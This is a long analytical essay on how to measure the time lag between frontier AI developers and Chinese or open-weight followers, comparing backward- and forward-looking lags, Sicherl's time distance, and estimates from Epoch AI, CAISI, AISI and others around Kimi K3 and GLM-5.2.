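In practice effort isn't constant. If ideas become harder to find and progress still speeds up, research effort must be growing, or AI must be making each researcher more productive. Suppose the leader's head start is worth one year of work at today's level of effort, and both developers' effort doubles every year. In three years the same work will take about six weeks, however hard the ideas have become, provided they are equally hard for both. The objection is right about the number of ideas, but the time lead still shrinks if both developers' effort grows on the same dates.

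For a follower that learns from the leader, however, harder ideas slow the frontier and, if copying is as easy as before, narrow the relative gap while lengthening the time lead. With φ at 1, a fall in the frontier's growth rate from 1 to 0.1 cuts the gap from 100% to 10% and lengthens the time lead from 0.69 to 0.95 years. So the two measures can move in opposite directions in a slowdown as well. If new ideas are also harder to copy, φ falls too, which lengthens the time lead further.

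AI could offset the growing difficulty by doing more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing power, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, although they think the effect is getting stronger and stress how uncertain both the data and the model are. If they are right, faster progress still requires more staff and computing power. If a follower can add these as quickly as the leader does, its delay will tend to shorten.

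Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the same two forces using a number similar to the reproduction number in epidemiology. It measures how much further improvement one improvement produces, after accounting for the growing difficulty of research. If the number is above 1, gains build on one another from one generation of systems to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. Fast progress alone doesn't show whether the number is above 1, because large budgets can also speed up progress.

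Burtsev then lets improvements pass between developers, and finds that the group's total return can be above 1 even if each developer's own return is below it. Suppose each improvement leads to further improvements worth 70% of it at the same developer and 50% at a rival. Neither developer could sustain the speed-up alone, but together they return 120%. If the leader stops sharing, its gains no longer come back to it through the rival's work. The total return falls below 1 and the self-sustaining speed-up ends for both, even though the leader still learns from its rival. Hoarding would then protect the time lead by adding to the leader's secrets and by slowing the follower down, but the leader would also lose much of its own speed.

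## What exactly is "time to catch up"?

The formulas so far treat the time lead as one number, but someone who says a developer is six months behind may be describing past releases, forecasting future ones or imagining what would happen if the leader stopped. These three estimates can differ by a factor of two for the same pair of developers on the same day.

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. Anyone can calculate it from scores and release dates, and it is what people usually mean by "months behind". The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's current level. It is a forecast of the time lead, so it depends on guesses about the follower's future staff, chips and methods. The leader-stops lag is how long the follower would need to reach that level if the leader halted today. A government considering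 a pause would want to know this lag.

Drawing level with a leader that keeps moving is a different matter again. Sicherl gives a formula for it in his work on wages. If the leader's level is R times the follower's, and the two grow at steady rates r(L) and r(F), they become equal after

ln R / (r(F) − r(L))

years. This never happens unless the follower grows faster.

### When the lags agree and when they part

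Suppose the frontier stands at 160 points on a capability scale and the follower at 153. If the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, the pace of the ECI since late 2024, it was at 153 six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months. The forward-looking lag depends on what happens from now on.

| From today | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain 14 points a year | 6 months | 6 months |
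| Both gain 28 points a year | 6 months | 3 months |
| Both gain 7 points a year | 6 months | 12 months |
| The leader jumps to 167, then both gain 14 points a year | 6 months | 12 months |
| The leader gains 14 points a year, the follower 10.5 | 6 months | 8 months |
| The leader gains 14 points a year, the follower 21 | 6 months | 4 months |

The two lags agree in the first row because the follower will climb through the same scores exactly as fast as the frontier did. If progress speeds up, the backward-looking lag makes the follower look further from today's frontier than it is, and if progress slows down, it makes the follower look closer. A jump by the leader doesn't affect this lag until the follower reaches the scores that the leader jumped over. In the last row, the follower passes today's frontier after four months but needs a year to catch up with the leader.

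The backward-looking lag also depends on the day of measurement. It grows by a month for every month the follower goes without a new model, because the follower's level stays the same while the date moves on. The next release may then cut it by several months. Figures published on the day a follower launches a strong model therefore tend to make the lag look short. The lag of Chinese models has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so one measurement is a weak guide to the next.

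If the follower learns nothing from the leader, its progress doesn't depend on whether the leader stops, so the leader-stops lag equals the forward-looking lag. The two lags differ when the follower copies. The follower in the earlier example, which copies 24 of its 30 ideas a year, needs three years if the leader stays 90 ideas ahead but six if the leader stops. Using the forward-looking lag to decide how long the leader could pause would, in this case, allow only half the time available.

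### Sicherl's time distance

A decade before his work on wages, Sicherl (1977), in *Time-distance approach to the analysis of dynamic aspects of inequalities*, applied the same approach to income inequality for the International Labour Organization. Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, presented it as a general way to compare data that change over time. He defines the time distance for a chosen level of an indicator, such as a wage or a score:

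time distance at level X = date the follower reaches X − date the leader reached X

Each level has its own time distance. The time distance at the follower's present level is the backward-looking lag. The time distance at the leader's present level is the forward-looking lag only if the leader has just reached that level. If the leader reached it three months ago, the time distance is three months longer than the forward-looking lag, which is counted from today.

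Sicherl points out that time distance doesn't depend on the scale when it comes straight from the data. Stretching the top of the scale or replacing every score with its logarithm doesn't change the dates on which each developer reached each level. An analyst loses this advantage by drawing trend lines through the scores, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another.

Time distance can also grow while the relative gap in level shrinks. *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators* (Sicherl, 1999) compared the number of internet hosts per person in Slovenia and Finland. At the end of 1996, Finland had 8.8 times as many as Slovenia, and Slovenia was about three years behind. By August 1999, the ratio had fallen to 8.0, but Slovenia was nearly five years behind because its growth had slowed sharply. Sicherl warned that the data might exaggerate the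 slowdown.

Sicherl's earlier figures on Finnish wages show how much the backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ. Between 1976 and 1981 women's lag grew from seven years to 11, even though men's percentage advantage shrank. Women's wages rose so little in those five years that they covered less than one year of men's earlier progress. At 1.3% a year, the rate he used for his extrapolation, women would have needed about 21 years to reach what men earned in 1981. Men had covered the same distance in 11 years, mostly during the fast growth of the early 1970s. Men's wages had almost stopped rising by 1981, so this was close to a case in which the leader stops. If men's wages had stayed at their 1981 level, women would have reached equality in the same 21 years.

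### Starting and stopping the clock

AI models come out at irregular intervals and rarely score exactly the same, so the two curves rise in steps. One way to handle this is to measure the time to catch up separately at many scores, such as every 5 percentage points on a benchmark. For each score, the time runs from when a closed model first crosses it to when an open-weight model first does.

On the ECI, for example, GPT-5 was the first model to reach a score of 150, on 7 August 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot AI caught up 8.4 months later, on 20 April 2026, with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that has 151.6 on Epoch AI's list. For a score of 151, the time to catch up was only five months, because no model had reached that score until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 153 on 18 November 2025. The two results differ by more than three months because the top score barely moved between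 August and November and then rose by more than three points in a day. Averaging over many scores and benchmarks evens out such irregularities.

(ECI scores shift a little when Epoch AI adds results and estimates them again. GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 in the example of two rising curves and 159.4 in the edition used here.)

To see whether gaps are growing, an analyst also has to give each one a date. The gap at 150 opened in August 2025 and closed in April 2026, so it could be dated to either month. Dating gaps to the leader's release, when they open, distorts the recent past. Suppose closed models cross two new scores every month, and open models always reach one of them after four months and the other after 12. The average gap is always eight months. An analyst who looks at the data at the end of December 2025 and dates gaps to the leader's release will find an average of eight months for 2024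 but four months for July 2025, because the longer gap from that month is still open and so is missing from the data. Open models will seem to be catching up even though the average gap hasn't changed.

Dating each gap to the follower's release avoids this. Two gaps close in December 2025, one that opened four months earlier, in August 2025, and one that opened 12 months earlier, in December 2024. Their average is eight months, as it should be. The present can then be compared with the past on equal terms. However, this lag is backward-looking. It measures how long the gaps that open models are closing now lasted, not how long the gaps that are still open will last. For those, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum.

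The method works best if every important model has taken every test. If the first open model capable of reaching a score never took the test, the measured gap continues until a later open model reaches that score, and the analyst has to find and exclude such cases. Luck also affects the measurement, since the first model to pass a score has often done slightly better than it would on a repeat. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a score early by luck and makes the measured gap somewhat too long.

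### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. That day, Fortune (2026) described it as a Chinese model on the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, months ahead of schedule. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models of the time, in overall performance.

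In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent analyst scaling01 (2026) tried to answer the question using the ECI. Epoch AI had not yet given K3 a score, so scaling01 first estimated one by converting from another index, which gave 158.3. Once the first benchmark results from Epoch AI and Moonshot AI were available, scaling01 calculated the score directly and got 155.5, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. This score and any conclusions drawn from it are preliminary and unofficial.

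On scaling01's figures, K3 scores between two OpenAI models. GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores just below K3, came out on 5 February 2026, 5.3 months before it. GPT-5.4 Pro, the next model above, came out on 5 March, 4.4 months before K3. The frontier reached K3's level between those two releases, so the backward-looking lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months.

That range covers the wait between releases but not the uncertainty in K3's score. On Epoch AI's scores for the closed models, K3's 90% range runs from the level of GPT-5.2, released seven months before K3, to that of GPT-5.5, released less than three months before it.

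### Neighbouring models or trend lines

Some analysts always measure the lag from a model that scored at least as high as the follower. For each open model that set a record among open models, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score. This method requires no choice of curve, and anyone can check the result. But it is biased towards short lags, and a single launch date can change the result by weeks. yaroslavvb also warns that it measures the lag only at the follower's own level. In June 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model 3.4 months older, while the best closed model scored nine points higher on the same index.

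The alternative is to fit a trend line to each side's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both sides alike and shows whether the gap is growing. On the ECI, it gives a backward-looking lag of 6.1 months. However, the result depends on the type of curve fitted, and a line through several years of data can hide a recent change. If K3 marked a real break with the Chinese trend, 6.1 months would overstate the lag.

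There is little sign of such a break. scaling01 thought the trend had changed only once or perhaps twice in about five years, and neither change involved model size, the most obvious new thing about K3. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* also placed the model's preliminary ECI score exactly on the Chinese trend line.

The choice of test made more difference than the choice of method. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines benchmarks using hand-chosen weights, scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months using neighbouring models and 2.9 months using trend lines. By Sicherl's argument, neighbouring models would give the same lag on this index and the ECI if the two differed only in scale, so the two indices must rank the models differently. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is particularly good at programming.

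K3 had no lag in some fields. The Decoder reported that it came first in a ranking of front-end code based on people's preferences, ahead of every American model tested. But it solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, where some American models came close to 90%. According to scaling01, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, which puts its lag there at more than seven months.

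### From K3 to Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview affects the forward-looking lag but not K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 scores well below it. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 and published a score only on Anthropic's own version of the index, and scaling01 converted that score to about 161 on the ECI, with a 90% range from 158 to 166. If the trend of the best Chinese models continues, they will reach 161 on 7 March 2027. On their own trends, Moonshot AI would reach it by 23 December 2026 and Z.ai by 31 December.

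These dates are 8.6 to 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, about twice the backward-looking lag. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the count starts in April, more than three months before K3 came out. Counting from April gives what Sicherl calls the time distance at a score of 161. The forward-looking lag in the strict sense starts at K3's release on 16 July and is 5.3 to 7.7 months. This is still longer than the 4.4 to 5.3 months from neighbouring models, but the difference is much smaller than when counting from April.

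For both Mythos Preview and K3, scaling01 used the release date, because comparing one developer's internal date with the other's public one would exaggerate the lag. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and counting from then would add six weeks. But K3 must also have existed inside Moonshot AI before July, and outsiders don't know for how long.

The projections have wide 90% ranges, which together run from late October 2026 to mid-June 2027. The range for the Chinese trend as a whole treats Mythos Preview's score of 161 as certain, but the estimate of that score spans eight points, or about seven months of progress at Moonshot AI's pace of 13.8 points a year.

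A projected trend also includes the effect of any help the follower has been getting. scaling01 attributes at least part of the recent Chinese progress to distillation from American models, though nobody knows how much. If American companies stopped at the level of Mythos Preview, Chinese companies would have less to gain from distillation as they approached that level, so the leader-stops lag would be longer than the projection.

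It is still unclear whether a Chinese model has reached that level since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on a cyber version of the ECI, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, just before or just after the launch of Mythos Preview. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3 gives an earlier date. Even a clear match would apply only to cyber capabilities, and K3's results in programming and mathematics show how much a model's lag can vary between fields.

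## How many months behind are today's followers?

Most published estimates put the best Chinese and open-weight models three to ten months behind the frontier. Epoch AI and CAISI have each made several, including CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated the lag in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, from the people who run the benchmark WeirdML, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports the gap in score rather than time. All the lags in the table are backward-looking.

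| Source | Followers | Period or date | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | ECI; scores within 1 point count as equal |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, or 7 ECI points | ECI; scores too close to tell apart count as equal |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 ECI points | ECI; scores too close to tell apart count as equal |
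| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, cyber only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Cyber version of the ECI |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months | 16 benchmarks, some private |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | 15 benchmarks, some private |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber only | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI's own cyber tests |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | 2026 | 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, 4 to 6 on public ones | Time between the first closed and the first open model to reach a score |
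| Stanford's AI Index | Chinese models | 2026 | 2.7% | Difference in score |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 on par with GPT-5.2 overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber. It did not give the lag in months, but the lag can be calculated from the models' release dates.

### The same model on different tests

The estimates would differ even if everyone had made them on the same day. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, and estimates of its lag on that date range from under a month to almost seven months.

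| Comparison | GLM-5.2 is level with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, for coding | A point between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6 to 2 |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| AISI, long cyber exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |
| ECI | The frontier just before Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |

CAISI agrees with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. Opus 4.6, which is older than either of the models Z.ai named, scored 60%.

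AISI's two results come from different kinds of cyber test. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes the narrow tasks as 70 tests of specific skills. The long exercises use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 was more than two months further behind on the ranges than on the narrow tasks, so a follower that has caught up on short tasks may still be behind on long ones. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap on its tests has narrowed.

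### When does a follower count as level?

Epoch AI's headline figure for open-weight models in 2026 is a lag of four months, and it puts their average gap at 8 ECI points. These figures seem to contradict each other, because the frontier has been gaining 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding that an open model has caught up. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a new random sample from its benchmark results and estimates the scores again. An open model counts as level with an earlier closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. It can therefore count as level with a closed model that is probably better. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose from four months to six.

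The choice of rule could roughly halve Kimi K2.6's measured lag. On central estimates, K2.6 was five months behind when it came out in April 2026, because its score of 151.6 is below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scored 154.2. The error margins of all three overlap widely. If K2.6 beats both closed models in at least one sample in 20, its lag is less than two and a half months, because it starts only with the next record, which GPT-5.3 Codex set on 5 February.

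The remaining difference, between six months and almost seven, is small enough to be due to rounding. The 90% range for the average gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months of progress.

Sparse data also make followers look closer under the 5% rule. A model tested on few benchmarks has a very uncertain score, so its score exceeds those of stronger models by chance in more of the samples. Six months is therefore a better central estimate than four for the lag of an open-weight model in the first half of 2026.

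The estimate's increase from three months to four since October 2025 is weak evidence that the gap has grown. The older estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI calculated it by averaging over the scores that both sides had reached, which leaves out every gap that was still open. The newer estimate averages over days. The estimates also cover different periods, and the older period includes several weeks in 2024 when the gap had closed. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was rated on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

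Llama also helps to explain why Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models is as high as seven months, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The longest Chinese lag was 14 months, and it ended in May 2024 when a Chinese model caught up with GPT-4. *How far behind are open models?* reports much the same results for Chinese open models as for all open models after Llama 3.1 appeared in July 2024, but a notably larger gap for the Chinese ones before that. The seven-month average therefore includes a period that is a poor guide to Chinese developers today. Epoch AI also used a different rule for the Chinese average, counting scores within one point as equal, which is usually stricter than the 5% rule.

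### Tests that developers can train on

*How far behind are open models?* found gaps almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The most likely reason is training to the test. Developers can include public questions in their training data or train on tasks that closely resemble them, and makers of open-weight models seem to do this more. The eight private benchmarks and nine public ones share no questions, yet both sets show the gap at its smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and growing since. The paper treats this as a sign that the trend is real, though not as proof.

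The study uses only about 110 data points, and many of those from 2023 and 2024 are scores that developers reported themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the code and made the first decisions about which points to keep. The authors overruled it several times, always to accept a point it had rejected.

Some private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The private questions of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, pass through the closed companies' servers whenever someone tests their models. If either kind of access helped closed models reach a score early, the measured gap would be too long.

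The authors also suspect that the gap is even longer in real work than on private tests, because closed companies have more business customers and more varied data, and depend less on benchmark results to attract attention. They call this speculation, and their data can't confirm it or rule it out.

This study and AISI's disagree even on the direction of the trend. The gap has grown since January 2025 in this study, but in AISI's it is smaller than it was for most of 2025. AISI tested only cyber skills, where open-weight developers may have made more progress than elsewhere.

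### How CAISI arrives at eight months

CAISI's estimate starts from individual tasks, whereas the ECI uses a model's overall score on each benchmark. CAISI calculates the chance that a model solves a task using the ECI formula without the slope. A given lead in capability therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, from hacking puzzles to mathematics problems. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. It then fitted one straight line to the models that had set US records and another to those that had set Chinese records. The US line is about eight months ahead.

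For V4 Pro, that result depends heavily on three of the nine benchmarks that CAISI reported. V4 Pro trailed badly on those three, but on four of the other six it scored higher than Opus 4.6, which was only two and a half months older.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
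| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

None of the three appears in DeepSeek's own report. Two are not public, which fits the suspicion that developers train on public tests. The third, CTF-Archive, is public, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Strong models now score about 90% or more on four of the six tests where V4 Pro keeps up, which leaves little room for a gap to show.

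The estimated lag also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test it lists under abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. By July, CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, so the estimates of eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2 come from different sets of tests. On seven of the eight benchmarks used for both models, their scores differ by no more than about two percentage points. Some of the apparent progress from eight months to six may therefore reflect the removal of ARC-AGI-2.

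In the discussion of *How far behind are open models?*, one reader noted that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for two models are lower than those from the benchmark's own organisers, with GPT-5.5 at 79% rather than 85% and Opus 4.6 at 63% rather than about 69%. The reader asked whether the study could use CAISI's result for V4 Pro. The reply was that this would not be ideal, because CAISI doesn't run the models in the same setting as the organisers.

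CAISI's notes explain part of the difference. CAISI reports the average over tasks, while the organisers combine results in another way. It also says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to its instructions, software tools and limits on text. Such differences hardly affect the lag if they lower every model's score alike. CAISI can point to its advance commitment to the set of tests in answer to the suspicion that it picked ones on which Chinese models do badly. Outsiders still can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI had not yet released a full account of its method when it published the estimate.

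The best support for CAISI's estimates comes from the ECI, which uses a different formula and mix of benchmarks. Its central estimates put V4 Pro 8.5 months behind and GLM-5.2 6.9 months behind, close to CAISI's eight and six. The conflict between CAISI's eight months and Epoch AI's four is also smaller than it looks. Epoch AI's 5% rule accounts for about two months of the four-month difference, and the choice of follower accounts for another part. V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model that CAISI had tested, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores almost two points higher on the ECI and was only five months behind.

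### Fourteen times the odds, or eight months

The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 sounds very different as a score. CAISI gives V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. In its July report, CAISI explains that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A gap of 460 points then means that V4 Pro's odds are lower by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

CAISI's May report uses a rounded rule that the odds triple for every 200 points, which gives an odds ratio of about 12.5. Given the error margins of the two scores, the ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to 18.

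The effect of a 14-fold difference in odds depends on the task. If GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving a problem, V4 Pro has about a 7% chance. If GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance, V4 Pro still has 88%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of problem, the models would score about 75% and 47%, and the odds calculated from those scores would differ only threefold. This is one reason the benchmark scores look closer than a factor of 14 suggests. Even on the hacking puzzles, where the models scored 71% and 32%, the odds differ only about fivefold.

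The eight months and the factor of 14 are two measures of the same gap. V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months before GPT-5.5. In those months the American frontier multiplied its odds by roughly 14. If it had advanced half as fast, the same 460-point gain would have taken 17 months.

Unlike the backward-looking lag, the score gap also changes with every new record. GPT-5.5 came out one day before V4 Pro. V4 Pro was only 199 points behind Opus 4.6, or about threefold odds. The lag is eight months whether GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 represents the frontier, because it is counted from GPT-5.

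In cyber, GLM-5.2's lag of about four months looks short because it leaves out a good deal of progress above GLM-5.2's level. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever observed. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, where they try to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview ten weeks before GLM-5.2 came out. The four-month lag doesn't show how long an open-weight model will need to reach 57%, which is what the forward-looking lag measures.

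A percentage gap between two scores depends on where the scale starts, so Stanford's figure of 2.7% doesn't show that the American lead is small. On the ECI, V4 Pro scores about 6% less than GPT-5.5. If Epoch AI had added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would be under 1%, even though the models would be the same. Converting 2.7% into months would also require knowing how fast the best score was rising.

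Conversely, when scores rise quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large gap in scores. On Epoch AI's benchmark of IKEA furniture assembly, which uses photos from three builds, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind on this benchmark. If scores rose evenly, that lag corresponds to about 36 percentage points.

### Running someone else's model

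Testers reach a closed model through its developer's servers, but someone has to install an open-weight model before it can be tested. Benchmark owners who want to keep their questions private often avoid Chinese companies' servers and rent access from other firms that promise to store nothing. The teams behind WeirdML, METR's time horizons and FrontierMath all do this. *How far behind are open models?* warns that such firms sometimes run a model with small, hard-to-detect faults. These faults would lower open models' scores, mostly on private benchmarks, and so lengthen the measured gaps that seem most trustworthy.

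CAISI avoids the problem by running the models itself. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the parameters and used a compressed version, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. CAISI checked the installation by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks.

Even so, small choices in testing had large effects. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a special instruction from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower, which is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on any of the three tests.

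CAISI also limits how much text a model may process on agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself, but it doesn't limit the cost. CAISI compared V4 Pro's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. If every model had the same budget in dollars, a cheap follower could make more attempts and might score closer to the frontier.

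The lag is longer for people who want to run a model on their own computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### After Kimi K3

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, some commentators thought the gap had all but gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted it with earlier estimates of six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of six to eight months, as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

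The ECI supports a smaller change. Epoch AI has since raised K3's score from a preliminary 155.5 to 157.3, which is still between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Its lag at release therefore remains 4.4 to 5.3 months. thezvi put the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and called this "less months than before, but the months are denser now". More progress now happens in a month, so a shorter lag needn't mean a smaller gap in capability.

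K3 was further behind in cyber. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint preliminary assessment, found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, CAISI's trend lines for cyber show both countries improving since early 2025, with China below the United States throughout.

Estimates for "Chinese models" can also give the impression that all American companies are ahead. The next table shows, for the best models of seven developers, how many months before each model's release the frontier first exceeded its score. It uses Epoch AI's ECI scores from 1 September 2026.

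| Developer | Best model | ECI | Release in 2026 | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 16 July | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 13 August | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 2 August | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 12 August | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, August version | 155.2 | 13 August | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5 August | 5.9 |
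| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 16 June | 6.9 |

The table leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which have set every record since December 2025, and developers whose best models score lower than GLM-5.2, such as MiniMax and Mistral AI. On these scores, xAI and Meta trail OpenAI and Anthropic by about as much as DeepSeek does. The exact order means little, since the 90% range for K3 alone covers five points, or about four months of progress. Google's position may look worse than it is, because Flash is its line of smaller models. But the American lead over China in 2026 is the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic, so an estimate for the whole country would overstate how far ahead other American developers are.

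The lags in the table apply to the day of release. By 1 September no Chinese model on Epoch AI's list had overtaken K3, so the Chinese lag had grown from 4.4 months to almost six without any change in the models.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

All these estimates date a model from its release, although its developer had it earlier. If both sides wait equally long before releasing, the lag stays the same. Otherwise,

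lag between developers = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the leader releases models one month after finishing them, the follower releases its own immediately, and the public lag is seven months. The follower is then actually eight months behind. If the leader starts holding its models for four months before release, the public lag shrinks to four months. The follower seems to have gained three months, even though neither side's research has changed pace.

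A model that the leader never releases doesn't change the backward-looking lag if it is far above the follower's level, because that lag is counted from an older, weaker model. But the true score gap is larger than the public one, and the follower needs more time to reach the leader's actual position than to reach its public one.

Epoch AI notes that companies may hold a model back for safety, for commercial reasons or to keep an advantage over competitors. For example, its database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician of May 2026 as unreleased and gives it no ECI score.

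Government testers have somewhat more access than the public. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, but in July CAISI also reported results for Mythos Preview. To measure the most that Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do, CAISI tested versions that ordinary customers can't use, with some safeguards switched off.

Outsiders rarely learn how long a developer had a model before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before its launch. If that delay were typical of American companies, and Chinese companies released their models as soon as they had them, a six-month lag between public releases would mean an actual lag of about seven and a half months.

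## Can exclusive ideas be counted?

Outsiders rarely see companies' secret methods, so they have to infer a lead in ideas from results. Even a full list of two companies' secrets would be hard to turn into a meaningful number.

Counting works better for published ideas. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) sorted computer science algorithms into families and dated them. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known. This count is possible because computer scientists publish their algorithms and largely agree on which ones tackle the same problem. AI companies have no agreed way to group their secret ideas. Their staff could count a new recipe that uses forty filters on training data as one idea or as forty.

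### Two ideas that outweigh the rest

Ideas also differ enormously in value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without several well-known improvements to measure how much computing power each one saves. Most saved less than half of the computing power. They then estimated that training became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

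Two innovations account for 88% of this gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The larger is the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It contributes a factor of 352. A better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from contributes a factor of 3.7. Everything else in the estimate contributes a factor of 2.6.

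Google published the transformer in 2017. If it had kept the design secret, the transformer would have counted as one exclusive idea, and a rival with three secret tweaks would have been two ideas ahead by that count.

The exact factors are uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 are extrapolated very far from them. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two designs' growth curves by a quarter, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the same two innovations still accounted for most of it. The experiments did not cover better training data or anything after 2023, including most of the work on reasoning models.

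### Ideas that work only together or only at scale

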